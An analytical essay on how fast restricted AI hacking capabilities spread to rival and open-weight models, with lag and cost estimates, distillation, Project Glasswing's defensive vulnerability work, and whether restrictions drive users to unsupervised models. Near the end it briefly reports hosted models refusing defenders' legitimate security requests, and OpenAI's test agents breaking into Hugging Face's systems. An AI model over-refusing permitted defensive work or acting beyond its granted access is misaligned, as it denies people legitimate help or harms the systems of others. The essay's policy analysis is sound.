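Another company with a hosted model is usually the first to catch up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6 percent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks, scoring 40.7 percent to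 Mythos Preview's 57.2 percent. A government can restrict such a rival by sending a second letter, at least if the rival is in its own country.

Open-weight developers are the next to match the restricted model, and a government letter can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded. Smaller models catch up after that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a 2025 finding on its page *Open-weight models* that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. By then, people can run a model with the restricted ability at home.

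People also get more out of the models they already have by improving the harness, the software that guides a model through a task, and restricting new models doesn't prevent this. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, describes work by the security engineer Niels Provos suggesting that a good harness can give existing models hacking abilities like those of the leading models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

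Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

This method favors open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as matching an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11), about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

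*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AISI, tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and in attacks on simulated networks. It found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models overall.

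| Who measured it, in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | The best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, spring | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

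The estimated lag depends heavily on the test used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but Epoch AI's figure for early 2026 was slightly higher than its three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025.

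### Why test scores can mislead

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and makers of open models may do this more. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. In CAISI's evaluation, it effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.8 on a public set of hard science questions, scoring 91.4 percent to Opus's 90.9. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7.

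Short tests also hide differences in reliability. If one model gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time and another 95 percent, they would look similar on a one-step test. But in a 32-step job where any mistake causes failure, the first would succeed about 72 percent of the time (0.99³²) and the second about 19 percent (0.95³²). This example exaggerates the difference because real agents can often recover from mistakes, but operating real tools usually does take many steps.

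One of UK AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The security company Irregular drew a similar conclusion from its own tests in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and attributed the gap less to basic knowledge than to reliability and efficiency over long operations.

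Averages can understate the risk, though. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker might not get ten tries, because the simulated network had no defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, but many small utilities also have nobody watching for alarms at night.

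The lag behind the best closed models may also be longer than any of these figures suggest, because companies don't release all their strongest models. A government that wants to know how soon criminals could have a particular ability would have to count from when a company first developed it, which outsiders may not know.

### The falling cost of the same ability

A restriction that works by making a model expensive to run weakens as costs fall. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 would cost about $77 after one year and about $6 after two.

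Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on one test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, while a rate of 13-fold a year would give only about 47-fold in 18 months. The cost of operating real tools may fall more slowly, since an agent that runs for hours also needs software, computers and sometimes people to check its work.

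Open models are often cheaper from the start. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. A cheap model that often fails can still be good value for an attacker who is willing to retry.

### Does distillation shorten the lag?

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, can save a developer a lot of work. A model learning to solve hard problems by itself has to make many failed attempts, whereas a stronger model's answers show it what a successful attempt looks like. The answers are more useful if they include the reasoning, which is why American companies try to hide it.

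Distillation can't remove the lag, because the stronger model has to exist first and the copier needs access to it. Restricting access to a hosted model may therefore delay copying as well as use. When only a few dozen organisations could use Mythos Preview, a Chinese developer had little chance to collect its answers.

It is hard to tell how much distillation has shortened the lag, because developers rarely publish everything they trained on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. One possible reason is that hosted models refuse many hacking requests, so their answers contain less to copy. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article on how Chinese laboratories keep up, calls Z.AI being very good at its job the simplest explanation for the company's progress. If that's right, stopping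 distillation would slow Z.AI less than American companies hope. The United States has limited chip sales to China since 2022, so the measurements above include whatever delay those limits cause. November's rule on rented chips might add to that delay, but it came too late to affect the measurements.

### What the time is for

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments should treat the leading models as an early warning and strengthen society's defences before dangerous abilities spread. When a model first gains such an ability, only a few companies can afford to build one like it, but the cost then falls until almost anyone can have one. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She would rather use this time to prepare than try to stop the spread for good, which would require more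 and more intrusive control over people's computers.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts such preparations by when they take effect. Some help avoid a harmful use of AI, some defend against it when somebody tries, and some remedy the damage. For example, the prospect of prison might deter some people from using an AI agent to hack a water company's pumps. A strong login could stop those who try anyway, and staff who can run the pumps by hand could restore the supply if an attack succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues recommend combining these preparations with restrictions on models, because they expect the restrictions to become less practical as more companies build advanced AI.

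The argument depends on whether defenders can finish in time. A utility can change its passwords in a week and practise manual control within a few months. Replacing old pump controllers that accept any command may take years, and a six-month delay would end before the utility had chosen a supplier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

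### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a real test of Toner's idea, though a company ran it rather than a government. It let 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, and promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic later described the project as giving defenders "a window of time" before similar models became widely available or reached malicious users.

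Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and the company's better methods of using them. Claude Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, which the maintainers fixed.

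Progress was much slower across open-source software as a whole, much of which volunteers maintain. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes the project's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6 percent | 12 percent |
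| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, but the number waiting for a fix tripled. Some of the later reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent many directly to maintainers without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. But Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of them. About 94 percent of the reviewed flaws were real. Critics who say maintainers have fixed only 1 or 2 percent of the flaws are including the unchecked ones.

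There weren't enough people to review and fix the flaws. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and several maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up, according to Aspen Digital. Mozilla has paid engineers who know its code, and it can send updates to users automatically, but a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings has neither advantage. In August, Anthropic announced a further $35 million in credits for open-source security, but free use of a model only partly replaces an engineer's time.

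A fix also helps only those who install it. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes a serious one in open62541, free software for OPC UA, one of the industrial protocols that can connect a model to a pump. The maker of a controller that uses this software has to add any fix to its product, and the water company then has to install it, which may mean taking a pump out of service. Until then, the published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

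Glasswing may have little time left before equally capable models are available elsewhere. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. In June, Anthropic's deputy security chief expected open-weight models to have advanced hacking abilities in another 7 to 10 months, or early 2027 (Converge Digest, 2026). But eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* notes that by August, Z.AI was reporting a score of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks. That is close to the 57.2 percent CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.AI and CAISI may have run the test differently. Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, far less than the 90 days or so that software makers and users usually get before a flaw is published.

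The early access wasn't fully exclusive either. Just Security reported that at least one group had got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's suppliers. The first partners were mostly large technology companies. More than four months after the launch, Anthropic was still working to add the model to security products that hospitals and utilities use, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A week later, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations such as water treatment plants had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

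Glasswing gave organisations useful time, but those that already had good engineers used it best. A government that restricts a model to gain time would help a small water company more by paying someone to install the fixes than by paying to find more flaws.

### Do restrictions push people to unsupervised models?

Some critics think such restrictions are pointless or harmful. A Lawfare article argues that open-weight models are already so useful for hacking that it is too late to keep these abilities from malicious users. Gomes's objection that people who lose legal access will go where nobody can monitor them also applies to temporary restrictions. When someone switches from Fable 5 to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, there is no longer a host that can block their requests or close their account. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop attacks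 on known flaws when asked to do so as an agent.

The timing in June fits this argument. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. A week later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley were praising the Chinese model, and it spread unusually fast among Vercel's customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues called the two months to late August a "breakout period" for open models.

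But GLM-5.2 was also cheap and probably the best open-weight model when it came out, so it would have attracted users anyway. Fable 5's customers could also have switched to Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model, which takes less effort than installing an open model. No published figures show how many of them moved to open models, or whether they went back when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Cloud companies that offer both open and closed models could probably find out by comparing customers' use of each before and after 12 June.

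Defenders also use open models. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself after OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Defenders who can't get a hosted model to help with security work have a good reason to download one that will. Since October, Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocked requests. This may keep more of them on models that a host supervises, but criminals are unlikely to apply and can use GLM-5.3 instead.
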